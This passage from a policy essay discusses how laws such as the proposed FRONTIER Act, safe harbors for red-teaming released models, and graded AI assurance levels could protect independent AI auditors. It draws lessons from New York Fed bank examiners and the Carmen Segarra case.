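Without the law it would have been 62.5%. The law removes most of the public's reason for wanting the evaluator to hold back, but not the private reason. Under the July bill, a developer could still drop a verifier at the end of a contract, and the other verifiers would notice. Setting a minimum term of several years, or requiring the department's approval for any dismissal, would address this more directly than a larger fine for refusing access.

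The calculation also depends on the successor being as willing to speak as the evaluator it replaces. The bill would require licensed verifiers to be independent of the AI industry, which might exclude a consulting firm like Accenture that sells AI services. But the department would decide what counts as independent, so a government friendly to the developers could set a weak standard.

### A safe harbor for testing released models

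Evaluators could speak more freely if they knew they could always test a model once it was on sale. Anyone can buy access to a released model, but developers' terms of service often forbid attempts to defeat its safeguards. A developer can suspend the account of someone who tries, or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that developers promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing faults, and not to suspend their accounts.

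The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to add a safe harbor for generative AI research to the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a proposed law on access to technology platforms. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbors, provided that auditors follow established good practice and someone can still be held responsible for harm. Without the first condition, a criminal caught attacking a model could claim to be an auditor.

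A safe harbor would not give evaluators access to unreleased models, so it can't replace a right of access. It would make losing that access less damaging, because the developer couldn't also close a dismissed evaluator's ordinary account. Small evaluators that aren't invited to test unreleased models would benefit most, because they could build a reputation by testing released models and then negotiate for access before release.

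### Grading how much an audit can prove

A law that required only "an audit" could let developers provide very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an audit's conclusions. The lowest, AAL-1, represents the best of current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the company as a whole. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, so Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

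Grades would give evaluators a less confrontational way to object. An auditor that received only training records from part of one model's development could award a low grade and explain why, without accusing anyone of bad faith. If a law required AAL-2, the developer would then have to widen the auditor's access to comply. The auditor might still hesitate to give a paying client a low grade, but citing written criteria would be easier than defending a personal judgement.

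Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, for example after an important change to a model. This would help evaluators that speak out, because a developer that expelled its auditor could not keep quoting last year's favourable report and would have to find a new auditor or do without. The proposal includes a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to revoke accreditation. This body might notice if a developer's audits became more favourable each time it changed auditors.

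### The bank examiners at the New York Fed

Anthropic compared METR's team to resident bank examiners, who have a legal right of access that AI evaluators lack. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stations examiners inside the largest banks, and a bank can't refuse them documents or expel them for an unwelcome finding. The examiners still failed to challenge the banks forcefully before the 2008 financial crisis, and the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why.

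Beim's confidential 2009 report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks, and so less aggressive in looking for problems and following them up. Beim largely blamed the Fed's culture, in which staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and the search for consensus weakened findings as they moved up the hierarchy. He recommended that the Fed hire people who would speak up and encourage them to disagree.

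Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed as an examiner in 2011 and was assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank lacked an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said that her superiors pressed her to change the finding and that the Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months, because she refused. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* made parts of them public.

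A senior Fed official had called a deal between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander legal but shady. After a meeting about the deal, an examiner suggested assuring Goldman that the Fed's questions were not necessarily criticism, so as not to discourage it from disclosing such things in future. The Fed could have demanded any document, but examiners have to know that a document exists before they can ask for it, and they often learn this from bankers who mention it voluntarily. The examiner was trying to protect this voluntary help, which no statute can guarantee.

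The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations, saying that it had dismissed her for poor performance and that it encouraged examiners to raise concerns. Dudley told a Senate subcommittee in November 2014 that a supervisor was less like a police officer than a fire warden, who makes sure a building is run safely. On that view, a good working relationship with the bank is part of doing the job well. A court dismissed Segarra's lawsuit in 2014 because the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so it never decided whose account was right. The published recordings are also a small selection, made by one party to the dispute.

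Beim's report is the stronger evidence, because the Fed commissioned it and had no motive to exaggerate its own failings. It shows that examiners with a right of access can remain largely deferential when they fear their own managers. If Segarra's account is accurate, her own employer retaliated against her, so Goldman had no need to. In the rule for choosing, a secure right of access brings the regulator's risk of exclusion close to zero, but individual examiners still risk their careers.

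The government evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act would be in the same position as the examiners, and the Commission's experts would be in a similar one if they hoped to be reappointed. Congress could let any member of an evaluation team attach a written dissent to the report and send it to a legislative committee. The FRONTIER Act would instead require a named partner to certify that each report omitted nothing important, so the person tempted to soften a finding would be personally responsible for leaving it out.

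AI evaluators may depend on informal help even more than bank examiners do. Banks keep standardised accounts, while a developer's most revealing experiment might be in a folder whose name means nothing to an outsider. Uncooperative engineers can answer every question literally and volunteer nothing. A law can punish a developer for withholding a document that the evaluator requested by name, but this kind of unhelpfulness would be hard to punish.

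### Developers' case against mandates

Developers' strongest objection to compulsory access is security. A foreign intelligence service might bribe or hack each new person who can reach a model's weights, and under a mandate developers could not turn down an evaluator whose protections look weak. Under the EU's rules, the Commission assesses an expert's security before appointment, but it would not bear most of the commercial loss if it judged badly. The FRONTIER Act would let developers impose security measures that are reasonable and narrowly designed to protect secrets. That seems a fair compromise, though developers and evaluators would probably argue about almost every case.

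The direct cost of an audit is a weaker objection. The FRONTIER Act's verification rules would cover companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. At the 0.05% that Koivula and Tlaie suggested for a common fund, a company that had spent $10 billion would contribute $5 million. Delay could cost much more. If a developer earning $50 billion a year expects a new model to raise its revenue by 10%, each month of delay would cost it about $417 million in revenue. The objection to delay applies to the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals, which could hold up a release. It applies little to the FRONTIER Act's regular reports, which a verifier could write while the company kept selling its models.

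Developers can also reasonably ask whether anyone is competent to do what the laws would require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews OpenAI's proposed blueprint for federal rules and finds that the third-party audits in it depend on methods that do not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their top two assurance levels. A compulsory audit by people who can't detect deception could be worse than none, because it would give a dangerous model an official-looking endorsement.

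The July version of the FRONTIER Act allows for this by starting the verification duty a year after the department licenses the first organisation with room for a client. If no applicant were good enough, the duty would never begin. The bill also asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many verifiers there are and how independent they seem. Evaluators would reply that they can't develop better methods for models they aren't allowed to study. Both sides have a point. It would make sense to start with compulsory access for a few experienced teams, and to require a verdict on whether a model is safe only once methods have improved.
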